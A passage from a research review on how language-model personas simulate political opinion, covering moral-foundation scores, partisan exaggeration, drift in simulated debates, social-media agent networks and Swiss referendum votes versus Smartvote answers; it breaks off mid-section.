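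Münker doesn't publish scores for the separate foundations, so the pattern his personas follow has to be inferred from the distances. A pull to the left is unlikely to explain most of the error. The conservative personas are on average 0.85 from the anonymous conservatives and 1.23 from the anonymous liberals. In a similar sample from the same website, real liberals and conservatives are only about 0.7 apart. A persona that had moved 0.85 from the conservatives towards the liberals would have passed the liberals and ended up much closer to them than to the conservatives. The conservative personas are instead farther from the liberals, so they seem to overshoot in the conservative direction.

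The distances also give a clue about how the personas overshoot. If a persona scores above both groups on every foundation, its distance from each group is its own average score minus the group's average. If liberals average 2.8 and conservatives 3.05, a persona averaging 4.0 is 1.2 from liberals and 0.95 from conservatives, a gap of 0.25. A persona averaging 4.5 is 0.5 farther from both groups, so the gap is still 0.25. With any other pattern of scores, the gap would usually change from one persona to the next.

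In Münker's appendix, the conservative versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 72B all have exactly the same gaps: 0.254 in the anonymous sample, 0.720 in the American one and 0.220 in the Korean one. This is most likely because these five personas scored higher than both real liberals and real conservatives on all five foundations. They would then value authority more than real conservatives do and value care more than real liberals do, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a caricature of a conservative. Münker's text describes the distances as mean squared errors and the caption describes them as absolute differences, but only absolute differences would produce these constant gaps.

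The prompt may have raised the scores further. It offers six labels, from 0 to 5, but limits replies to 1 through 5, so a model that follows the instructions can't choose 0, the label for strong disagreement. This probably has little effect on the care scores, since even real conservatives average above 3 there. The study is also narrower than its subtitle, "Unaligned Moral Values in Agent-centric Simulations", suggests. The personas are one line long, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and no agents interact.

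Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) report results for each moral foundation separately in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna. Each model responded to a set of moral statements with no role, then as someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, and finally as detailed characters based on Pew surveys. One conservative character is John Davidson, a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in Iowa.

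People also exaggerate when they imitate a political type. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans fill in parts of the MFQ as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. The table shows how far each imitation was from the average answers of real conservatives, in points on a six-step scale. The last column uses only the MFQ's agreement items, which are closest to the statements the models rated.

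| | Models, no role | Models, told to be conservative | Models, detailed character | People imitating a conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.73 | +0.80 | +0.56 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | +0.97 | +0.63 | +0.29 | −0.50 |
| Loyalty | +0.66 | +0.80 | +1.13 | +0.64 |
| Authority | +0.48 | +0.44 | +1.38 | +0.50 |
| Purity | +0.65 | +0.49 | +1.38 | +0.70 |

(Smith-Vaniz and colleagues print the 0.49 for purity with a minus sign, but their comparison of the same answers with the default ones implies a plus.)

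The models scored above real conservatives on every foundation, even when they were given no role to play. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues mention a general tendency to agree as one possible reason. This tendency would also explain why the default answers differed significantly from the conservative role-play only on fairness, since agreeing with everything produces similar scores on all foundations, a pattern that looks conservative.

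With the short instruction, the excess is about the same on all five foundations, as we would expect from a habit of agreeing. The detailed characters add exaggeration beyond this. Their average excess is 0.95 points. After subtracting it, care and fairness are 0.4 to 0.7 points too low and the other three foundations are 0.2 to 0.4 points too high, which resembles the stereotype in the last column. The gaps on authority and purity are very large, at 2.6 and 2.3 standard deviations.

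The overall excess is less certain than the differences between foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe their scale as running from 1 to 6, but their prompt asks for a number from 0 to 5. If they didn't align the two scales before comparing models with people, every score could be off by the same amount. They also pool four models that may behave differently, and their human data are from 2009.

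Other evidence does point to a leftward lean. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), one set of personas voted more Democratic than the real electorate in all nine states tested and picked the winning party in only five. In California, 98.2% of the personas voted Democratic and none voted Republican. Bisbee and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5, playing an "average" citizen, answered more like Democrats than Republicans. These results are compatible with overshooting, because the model may fill in a person's politics from its own default lean when the description leaves them open, and exaggerate the ideology when the description names one. Nobody has tested this directly by adding and removing the political label from the same personas across many current models.

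A model's left-wing default and its exaggerated picture of conservatives could have a common cause. Participants in Graham's study exaggerated the differences between liberals and conservatives, and liberals did so most. Liberals underestimated how relevant conservatives find suffering and harm by 1.5 standard deviations, while conservatives themselves underestimated it by 0.44. If liberals wrote much of the training text about conservatives, a model could learn both errors from that text.

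### From moral values to Compass positions

A persona can also be built from moral values, with no mention of politics. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, a set of answers to a moral questionnaire. In one version the answers endorsed a value such as care, and in the other they rejected it. The model then took the Political Compass Test. The shift is the Compass score after endorsement minus the score after rejection:

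| Value | Economic, model answers as itself | Social, model answers as itself | Economic, model courts a voter | Social, model courts a voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.39 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −8.44 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | +1.91 | +8.34 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | +3.64 | +9.28 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 | +1.15 | +7.09 |

Negative numbers mean a shift to the economic left or towards social libertarianism. In the first two columns of numbers, the model answers as if the moral profile were its own. In the last two, it plays a political strategist choosing answers to appeal to a voter with that profile.

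The directions of the shifts fit moral foundations theory. Care and fairness go with left-libertarian answers, and the other three foundations go mainly with authoritarian ones. An earlier steering experiment by Yu and colleagues, which changed the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, found no such reliable link. One reason may be that a prompt lets the model identify the kind of person who holds these values and answer as that type would. The shifts for all five foundations were larger when the model was predicting what would persuade someone else, which fits this explanation.

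These shifts are very large for a scale from −10 to +10, partly because each one compares a person who endorses a value completely with someone who rejects it completely. Few real people reject care. Yuan and colleagues did compare the models with people on two broader ethical positions: utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They recruited 100 people, grouped them by their answers to moral dilemmas, and kept 30 in each group.

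| | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, people | +0.77 | +1.86 |
| Utilitarianism, models as themselves | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Utilitarianism, models courting a voter | +3.50 | +4.60 |
| Deontology, people | −1.34 | −1.52 |
| Deontology, models as themselves | −1.49 | −0.68 |
| Deontology, models courting a voter | −1.47 | −1.65 |

For utilitarianism, the models' economic shift was three times as large as people's, but their social shift matched people's. For deontology, the models' shifts were close to people's or smaller. So models don't exaggerate every link between morals and politics, although the human figures are uncertain because they come from groups of 30. The study has no human comparison for the five moral foundations, where the models' shifts were mostly much larger.

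### Richer personas and newer models

Most of the studies above used older models, often with personas only a line or two long. In 2026 tests, newer models still exaggerated, and adding detail to the personas didn't fix this.

Simulated answers still vary far less than real ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans with real ones in the World Values Survey on 27 questions. The simulated answers varied less on every question, and their standard deviation was generally only about a quarter of the real one. The main exception was homosexuality, where it was around 70% of the real one, perhaps because the models had learned that Singaporeans disagree about it.

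Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked at whole people instead of single questions. A simulated population can have the right share of people in favour of gun control and the right share who attend church, yet combine these answers in ways that no real person does. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point and calculated

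coverage gap = D(real → simulated) / D(real → real)

Here D(real → simulated) is the distance from a real respondent to the most similar simulated one, taken at the 95th percentile to reflect the people the simulation covers worst. D(real → real) is the same distance to the most similar other real respondent. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. The six main models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the ANES, even though many of the ANES personas included party and ideology.

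A random method, used for comparison, drew each answer from the real distribution for that question and ignored all the other questions. It scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than any of the six models. The comparison favours the random method, which used the real answers, but it shows how little the models' knowledge of people contributed. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the random method or beat it in some settings. None did as well as a simple statistical model that also used the real correlations between pairs of questions.

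The most direct test of exaggerated partisanship is by Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. On a survey about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, the simulated publics compared with the human one as follows, where 1 means the same as people:

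| | Qwen 3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

On two further surveys, Qwen and Gemma made the party gap 1.4 to 1.8 times as large as it is among real people. Simulated Republicans mostly agree with their party, while many real ones disagree with it on climate or taxes. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models, differed most from real people on every measure. But it answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have made its answers more consistent than those of Qwen and Gemma.

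Bang and colleagues found that life stories, which seem an obvious way to make personas more individual, mainly add noise on Qwen. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time. Personas with backstories, higher temperatures or an instruction to be diverse did so 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. Their opinions looked less partisan partly because they were less stable. When the researchers made the answers as consistent as people's, the excess correlation between issues returned.

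Their alternative specifies how each persona differs from its party. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about six values such as tradition and security, and where they disagree with their own side. For example, a Democrat might be "somewhat more conservative" than other Democrats on taxes. The least engaged personas are set to disagree with their side on about 81% of topics, and the most engaged on none. This follows a long-standing finding that people who pay less attention to politics hold less uniform views.

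The researchers then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust them to match the real distribution of answers within each party. This adjustment necessarily removes the exaggerated party gap, but it requires a real survey of the population being simulated. To test whether the personas improve on the adjustment alone, Bang and colleagues compared all the correlations between questions with those in human answers. For Qwen, with answers about 90% as stable as people's, the error was 1.65 with the new personas and 2.15 with the best alternative. The difference between two samples of real people was 1.10. On GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same adjustment, the method's error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for simply telling personas that real people often hold mixed views.

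The improved personas still react too strongly to what they read. In an experiment with real people, news stories about topics such as crime or health care shifted support for spending on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary Qwen personas shifted by 0.64 and the improved ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

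## Simulations in which agents debate, post and decide

Personas that overreact to a news story become a bigger problem when they talk to each other, because each persona reads the replies before its own. In simulated debates, agents playing partisans often drift towards the view the model gives when it isn't assigned a party. On simulated social media, they tend instead to exaggerate the politics of the people they play.

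### One debate, turn by turn

A language model doesn't retain earlier turns, so for each reply the program running the simulation gives it a prompt containing the agent's persona, the topic and the conversation so far. The program adds the reply to the conversation, then does the same for the next agent. Usually one model generates the replies for all the agents. At intervals the program also prompts each agent to rate its attitude to the topic, so that researchers can plot how opinions change.

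*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that later debate studies have built on. The researchers had the model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, from prompts that stated each party's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. These were the four problems whose seriousness Republicans and Democrats disagreed about most in a Pew survey. They also created a "default" agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". This is still a persona, but it has no politics, so its ratings should be close to the model's default answers.

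The agents spoke in turn, starting with one chosen at random. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The program kept these ratings out of the conversation, so no agent saw another's rating or its own earlier ones. The researchers ran each experiment 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings.

In one debate about climate change, Amelia is a Democrat, Andrew is a Republican and Dominik is the default agent. After the initial ratings, Amelia speaks first and calls for immediate action. Andrew's prompt now contains his life story, the topic and Amelia's statement. He replies that he believes in smaller government, that human activity isn't the only cause of climate change and that the proposed solutions would cripple the economy. Dominik's prompt contains both statements. He replies that the evidence of human impact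 is overwhelming and that the right solutions would help the economy too. After this round, the program prompts all three for a new rating.

In the second round, Andrew still warns about lost jobs but now wants a balance between climate action and the economy. In the third, he is "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", although he still considers illegal immigration more urgent. By then he has read five statements in favour of action and made only two against it. A person in his position might also moderate his views, so this debate alone can't show that the model's own view caused the change.

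### Drift towards the default agent

Across the 40 repetitions with GPT-3.5, the default agent's ratings hardly changed during a debate, while the partisans' ratings moved towards the default agent's. On climate change, gun violence and racism, the default agent started on the Democratic side, and the Republicans moved a long way. On illegal immigration, it started between the parties, and both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round, and there was little after the third. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, gave similar results, except that in Mistral only the partisan further from the default agent moved.

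Repeated questioning can't explain the drift. The agents gave their ratings at temperature zero and couldn't see their earlier ones, so without a conversation they would have received the same prompt and given the same answer each time. Being outnumbered can't fully explain it either, because when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, the partisans still moved towards the view it had expressed in other debates.

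Republican agents also became more moderate when the researchers paired them with other Republicans, with or without the default agent. People seem to do the reverse. Hobolt and colleagues (2023) found that discussing government policy in like-minded groups increased polarisation among Labour and Conservative supporters in England. Calling the agents' exchange a "conversation" instead of a "debate" in the prompt made no significant difference, which suggests that the word "debate" had not led the model to supply an opposing side where there was none.

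### Retraining the model behind the characters

These results show only that the partisans' drift is correlated with the default agent's view. Both could result from something else, such as a habit of making concessions that the model learned in post-training. To test whether the model's own leaning caused the drift, the researchers changed that leaning and ran the debates again.

The researchers wrote ten neutral questions about American politics and had the model produce 90 more like them. A Republican agent answered each of the 100 questions 20 times, and the researchers trained Mistral 7B on those 2,000 answers. They then put the original characters, with their life stories unchanged, back into the same debates. All three agents rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers moved the ratings the other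 way or left them almost unchanged.

Only the model changed with training, while the characters, topics and format stayed the same, so the change in the model must have caused the difference in the ratings. Republican and Democratic training had opposite effects, which a general habit of making concessions wouldn't explain.

Training can also damage a model, so the researchers checked its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table shows how serious the default agent considered racism at the end of a debate:

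| Version of Mistral 7B | Racism rating (0–10) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Republican training, lightest | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Republican training, heaviest | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Republican training with preference step | 0.4 | 57.0% |

In the preference step, the model learned to favour the Republican agent's answers over the Democratic agent's. This version moved furthest to the right but lost only two points on the exam, so a model can shift a long way politically without doing much worse on the exam.

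The experiment doesn't isolate the default opinion as the cause, because training on 2,000 Republican answers also teaches the model Republican arguments and phrases, which could affect how it plays any character. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports a related result from debates between models and users. Several model families were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, and training the models on different political material could substantially change that order.

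### Later debates and current models

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the three-way debates with five other models, including Llama 3.2, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. They had Mistral 7B score each statement from 1 to 7 instead of asking the agents to rate themselves. The topics were more specific, such as whether a city should accept a factory that would bring jobs but increase emissions.

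Republican agents again tended to move towards the Democrats, who mostly stayed where they were. This didn't happen on every topic. On gun control, Llama's Republican agent softened at first and then became more opposed than before. Early in the debates, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but this difference had disappeared by the closing statements.

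Two agents from the same party didn't become more extreme when they debated alone, which matches the 2024 result. When a neutral agent joined them, pairs of Republicans became more extreme on illegal immigration, and pairs of Democrats became more extreme on gun violence and abortion. Bandaru and colleagues call these echo chambers. The partisans were instructed to try to influence the neutral agent, which may have contributed to the shift. Without a neutral agent, one of the two Republicans often ignored its persona and argued the other side.

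The most recent test, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, November 2026), suggests that drift depends heavily on the model. Groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Five agents, such as a climate scientist, were strongly in favour, and five, such as the head of a taxpayers' union, were strongly against. After each round, every agent rated six statements, three for the subsidies and three against, which gave it a score from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour).

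The researchers also ran a control in which the agents answered the same questions for 20 rounds without discussion. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ten scores. If half the agents were at −0.7 and half at +0.7, the spread would be 0.7.

| Model | Final spread, no discussion | Final spread, with discussion | Still on own side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
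| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Every agent stayed on its own side when there was no discussion, but with discussion, 40% of Opus 5's agents left theirs. Half of these crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle. GPT-4.1's agents stayed on their own sides even with discussion, and those in favour of subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on average.

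With less committed personas, some of the movement was not caused by persuasion. Opus 5's spread fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without any discussion, about as much as it fell with discussion. Unlike the agents in the 2024 experiment, these agents could see their own recent answers, so small changes could build up from round to round.

The study had no default agent, so it can't show whether the agents were converging on each model's own view. One of Gemini's results is evidence against a general pull to the left. With the less committed personas, the curve that best fitted most of its discussions had the agents moving towards −0.29, or mild opposition to subsidies. The models ranked similarly when the topic was a four-day working week, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across six models. Both topics are economic, so the results may not apply to abortion or immigration.

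### How people change their minds

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents' opinions converge as much as people's do. In groups of four, 2,788 Americans each gave a private opinion on one of 107 topics, discussed it with the other three members one at a time, and gave their opinion again. The researchers then built an agent for each participant, gave it that person's starting opinion and reasons, and had the agents hold the discussions. The agents' opinions converged much more than the participants' did.

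Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied one step of this process. They had 391 British participants read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, including universal basic income, and rate their agreement before and after. Six models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating, the comments and details about the person. People mostly kept their opinion but sometimes changed it a lot, whereas the models predicted smaller, more frequent changes. The models also couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing.

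When the models were given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant error in one direction. When they had to guess the starting opinion as well, all six made systematic errors. Pohl and colleagues warn that a long simulation could get worse as it goes on, because each round starts from opinions the model produced in the round before.

### Replies and networks on social media

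When an agent writes a single political post, its main fault is often exaggeration. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to posts that 1,186 real X users had answered. These users had all posted about the 2024 American election. One version of the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, and the other replaced that number with the user's name, profile text and 30 of their posts.

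A classifier then labelled each reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. When DeepSeek was given only the number, its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time, compared with 95% when it was given the posts. For users whose own posts were neutral on average, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The model could infer from the posts which side someone was on, but not how often that person wrote something non-partisan.

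The researchers measure consistency by counting a reply that matches the user's side as 1, a neutral reply as 0.5 and a reply for the other side as 0, then averaging. A perfect score can be a bad sign, because the agent may be more consistently partisan than the user it imitates. For example, a Republican user who writes four pro-Republican replies and six neutral ones scores 0.7, while an agent imitating that user scores 1 if it writes ten pro-Republican replies.

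The exaggeration also affected style. About 13% of people's replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, but Mistral put emojis and hashtags in over 49% of its replies when the prompt included the users' posts. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in people's, and hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often. About 5% of people's replies were toxic, meaning rude enough to drive others out of a discussion, and the Gemini models exceeded that rate when given the users' posts.

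Some of this may come from the design. The example posts were all about the election, which makes a user look more political than they are, and the prompt limited replies to 100 characters, which favours slogans.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for exaggeration in general. The models overused partisan hashtags only slightly more in Republican replies than in Democratic ones. When the models had only the political number, most agents playing Republicans were less consistently partisan than the real users.

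Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, studied what happens when exaggerated agents form a network. They based 500 agents on respondents to the 2020 ANES survey and put them on a simulated version of Twitter for 5,000 steps. At each step, an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. An agent that reposted something could also follow the post's author. In the main version, five of the ten posts came from accounts the agent followed, and an algorithm chose the other five, favouring authors from the opposing party.

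The full personas listed what the agent loves and hates, based on survey ratings of 90 or above and 10 or below, and stated the agent's party and 2020 vote. The researchers removed these three layers one after another. With all three removed, a persona still described the person's ideology, demographics, interests and most important political issues.

When agents had full personas, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other was 15 points larger than among the real respondents. All the Democratic agents described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican agents said the same of Democrats. Almost no agent followed anyone from the other party, even though the algorithm promoted the other party's posts. A researcher who tested only these personas might conclude that such an algorithm can't reduce polarisation.

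Removing the love and hate lists brought the warmth gap down to the real figure but didn't affect whom the agents said they would follow. With the party label also removed, Republican agents followed Democrats at about the rate seen in real networks. Democratic agents followed Republicans at a realistic rate only after their past vote was removed too, but by then the warmth gap was too small, so no version of the personas was realistic on every measure.

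The real networks are also imperfect benchmarks. One consists of state legislators, among whom 21.5% of connections cross party lines, and the other consists of people who follow politicians. Ordinary users may well have more cross-party connections than either group, so even the personas that look most realistic could be too partisan.

The public profiles that agents saw of one another mattered much less than the private personas. Deleting partisan statements from the profiles alone had little effect. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to every persona didn't reduce political polarisation either. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them. Someone who rarely thinks about the National Rifle Association may still rate it 5 out of 100. In a persona this becomes "You hate the NRA", and the model treats it as an instruction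 that always applies. The main results are from GPT-4o mini, but the researchers report the same pattern in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

### Everyday decisions

Political personas can also produce stereotyped choices when the decision has little to do with politics. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write everyday scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. For each race, gender or political group in a comparison, the model played 20 people with different names, backgrounds and personalities. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

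Very conservative personas tended to avoid digital options. In one scenario, 25% of them completed the census online, while everyone in the other four political groups did. In another, all 20 preferred a paper planner to their building's shared reminder system, which every liberal and very liberal persona used. When the researchers ran 306 of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the order of the groups was broadly the same in more than 90% of them.

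In 48.6% of the 506 scenarios, all 20 agents in at least one group made the same choice. This shows how uniform simulated groups can be, but it isn't an estimate for everyday decisions, because the researchers selected scenarios to find differences between groups. They dropped scenarios where those differences were small and rewrote failed ones up to three times.

All 20 personas in a group can also agree by chance, even if the model represents the group as somewhat diverse. If each persona independently has a 90% chance of choosing an option, all 20 will choose it about 12% of the time. With four such groups, at least one will be unanimous about 40% of the time. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show how often 20 real conservatives would agree.

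People's impressions are a poor substitute for that comparison. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which scenarios most needed a review for bias. Some participants accepted a difference between groups because it matched their own stereotypes and objected to another because it didn't.

### How agents can both drift and exaggerate

Drift and exaggeration are compatible because they can occur at different stages. An agent writing a single post has a prompt full of cues about the person, and exaggerates them. In a debate, the persona stays the same length while the conversation grows. The model's own writing makes up more and more of what the agent reads, so the persona probably has less influence.

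An agent's language can also be exaggerated even as its position moderates. In the climate debate, Andrew still sounded like a stock Republican, bringing up illegal immigration in his first and third statements while he gave ground on climate policy. A measure of partisan language would have shown exaggeration, though a rating of his position might have shown moderation.

Together, the two errors can make a simulation look better than it is. Suppose real Republicans rate the seriousness of climate change at 4 on average, and a Republican agent starts at 1 and drifts to 5. Its error shrinks from 3 points to 1, although neither the starting point nor the change was realistic. Researchers who compare only the agent's final rating with a poll might think the debate made the agent more realistic.

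The dominant error also depends on the model and the persona. In the discussions about electric cars, agents were given the same instructions, but GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme while Opus 5's agents moved towards the middle. In the British study, where personas included demographics and personality traits but no party, the models guessed that people's starting opinions were more neutral than they were. An explicit political label seems to be an important cause of exaggeration, though the British study also covered different topics from the American ones.

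### Agents built from interviews

Defenders of simulation argue that most of these agents fail because researchers tell the model too little about the person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views on society. They put each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person.

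The agents gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between ideological groups, which suggests less stereotyping. In economic games, where participants divided or invested real money, the interviews did not significantly reduce the size of the errors.

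The interview agents also took part in five psychology experiments, and their effects correlated with those in people at 0.98. One experiment had a far larger effect than the others, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. In the four experiments that produced an effect in people, the agents' effects were between 1.3 and 9 times as large, so the agents were still overreacting. Simulated effects can closely track the differences between experiments even if every one is too large. The same caution applies to a test cited in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in effects across 70 experiments, after adjustment for measurement error.

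The advantage of two-hour interviews looks smaller in a later version of the paper, which Park, Zou and colleagues retitled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. According to the revised abstract, agents given interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency, and agents given survey answers did almost as well, at 82%. Agents given both reached 86%, and agents given only demographics reached 74%.

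Other evidence suggests that survey answers add very little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that agents given up to 500 of a person's own survey answers had an accuracy of 0.757, compared with 0.765 for agents given only demographics. In a larger study of similar agents, the average correlation between the agents' answers and those of the real people was only 0.20. One possible reason these results conflict with Park's is that some of Park's agents had seen a person's answers to other questions from the same survey, which makes the remaining answers easier to predict.

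Park's agents also answered on their own rather than in a debate, so these tests don't show whether a detailed life story would stop an agent from drifting. The most direct evidence on reducing drift comes from training on real discussions. When Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on what people had written in their four-person groups, the agents converged less, including in groups and on topics that weren't in the training data. They still didn't change their opinions in quite the way people did.

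## Questionnaire answers compared with choices in concrete cases

Most agents in these simulations played a character, so their behaviour can't show whether a model acts on its own default answers. To test that, researchers leave out the character, record which position or value the model endorses in general, and then make it choose between options in a particular case. In the main political study of this kind, models that looked left of centre on a questionnaire voted more like centrists on real referendums. Studies of values also find that models' choices only loosely match the values they endorse, although telling a model to hold a value clearly changes its choices.

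### From a questionnaire to 48 referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, with their votes on 48 proposals from Swiss national ballots.

The 2023 Smartvote has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are yes, rather yes, rather no and no, which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler put the questions to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough of them, and compared these with 184 members of parliament. The agreement between a model and a party is

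agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model − party)² / 100²)

If the model answers "rather yes" and the party answers "yes", the difference is 25 and their agreement on that question is 94. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", their agreement is 0.

Barmettler had nine leading models vote yes or no on the referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, including a proposed ban on face coverings. The prompt gave the title, the date and text from the official booklet in German, French, Italian or Romansh. This text was either the summary alone, the summary with background, or everything including both sides' arguments. The main results use the German summary alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote in 98% of these cases, which left eight models. Agreement with a party was now the share of referendums on which the model's vote matched the party's official recommendation.

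Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right: the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party (SVP). The correlation between a party's place in this order and a model's agreement with it measures whether the model tends to agree more with parties on the left or on the right. A value of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from left to right.

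| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with party position | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Agreement with the SP minus agreement with the Centre | +4 points | −22 points |

All eight correlations moved in the same direction. In five of the eight models, the party of closest agreement changed from the SP or the Greens to the Centre. The average correlation is positive, but this doesn't mean that the models became right-wing. A model that agrees most with the Centre, a party in the middle, followed by the FDP, the Green Liberals, the SVP, the SP and the Greens, has a correlation of 0.54.

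A model's Smartvote position also didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models that is compatible with a wide range of true values. The models' Smartvote answers were also too similar to provide much basis for prediction. On the main left–right dimension, the 66 models varied less than the members of most single parties.

The paper's title overstates the contrast in its data. Barmettler placed the models on a map of parliament based on members' Smartvote answers. The models were left of the average member but closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre, so they were already centre-left before they voted on anything.

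The same political position could produce both results. In a referendum, the choice is between a proposal and the current law. Suppose that on a left-right scale the current law is at 0, a left-wing initiative at −8, the SP at −7 and a model at −3. The SP votes yes because it is closer to the initiative, and the model votes no because it is closer to the current law. On a milder proposal at −4, both vote yes. A centre-left model could therefore agree with the left on a questionnaire of moderate proposals and with the centre on more radical ones. Barmettler didn't measure how radical the 48 proposals were.

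### Voting no almost every time

Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. To see whether these rejections were political, Barmettler identified 23 proposals on which yes was the progressive vote and 17 on which it was the conservative one. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Neither difference was significant, so the rejections look like a preference for the status quo rather than for one political side.

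A model that tends to vote no regardless of the proposal can appear to have a political leaning. Suppose a left-wing party recommends yes on all 23 progressive proposals and no on all 17 conservative ones, and a right-wing party does the opposite. A model that always votes no agrees with the left-wing party on 42.5% of the proposals and with the right-wing party on 57.5%.

Barmettler favours this kind of reluctance as the explanation for the move to the centre, since left-wing parties support change more often. This fits Grok and Mistral, but the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals, and their agreement shifted in the same direction. Grok and Mistral were also selective. The published figures imply that 22 of the 48 proposals passed and that all 11 yes votes from these two models went to those 22.

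The language of the prompt also affects how often some models vote no:

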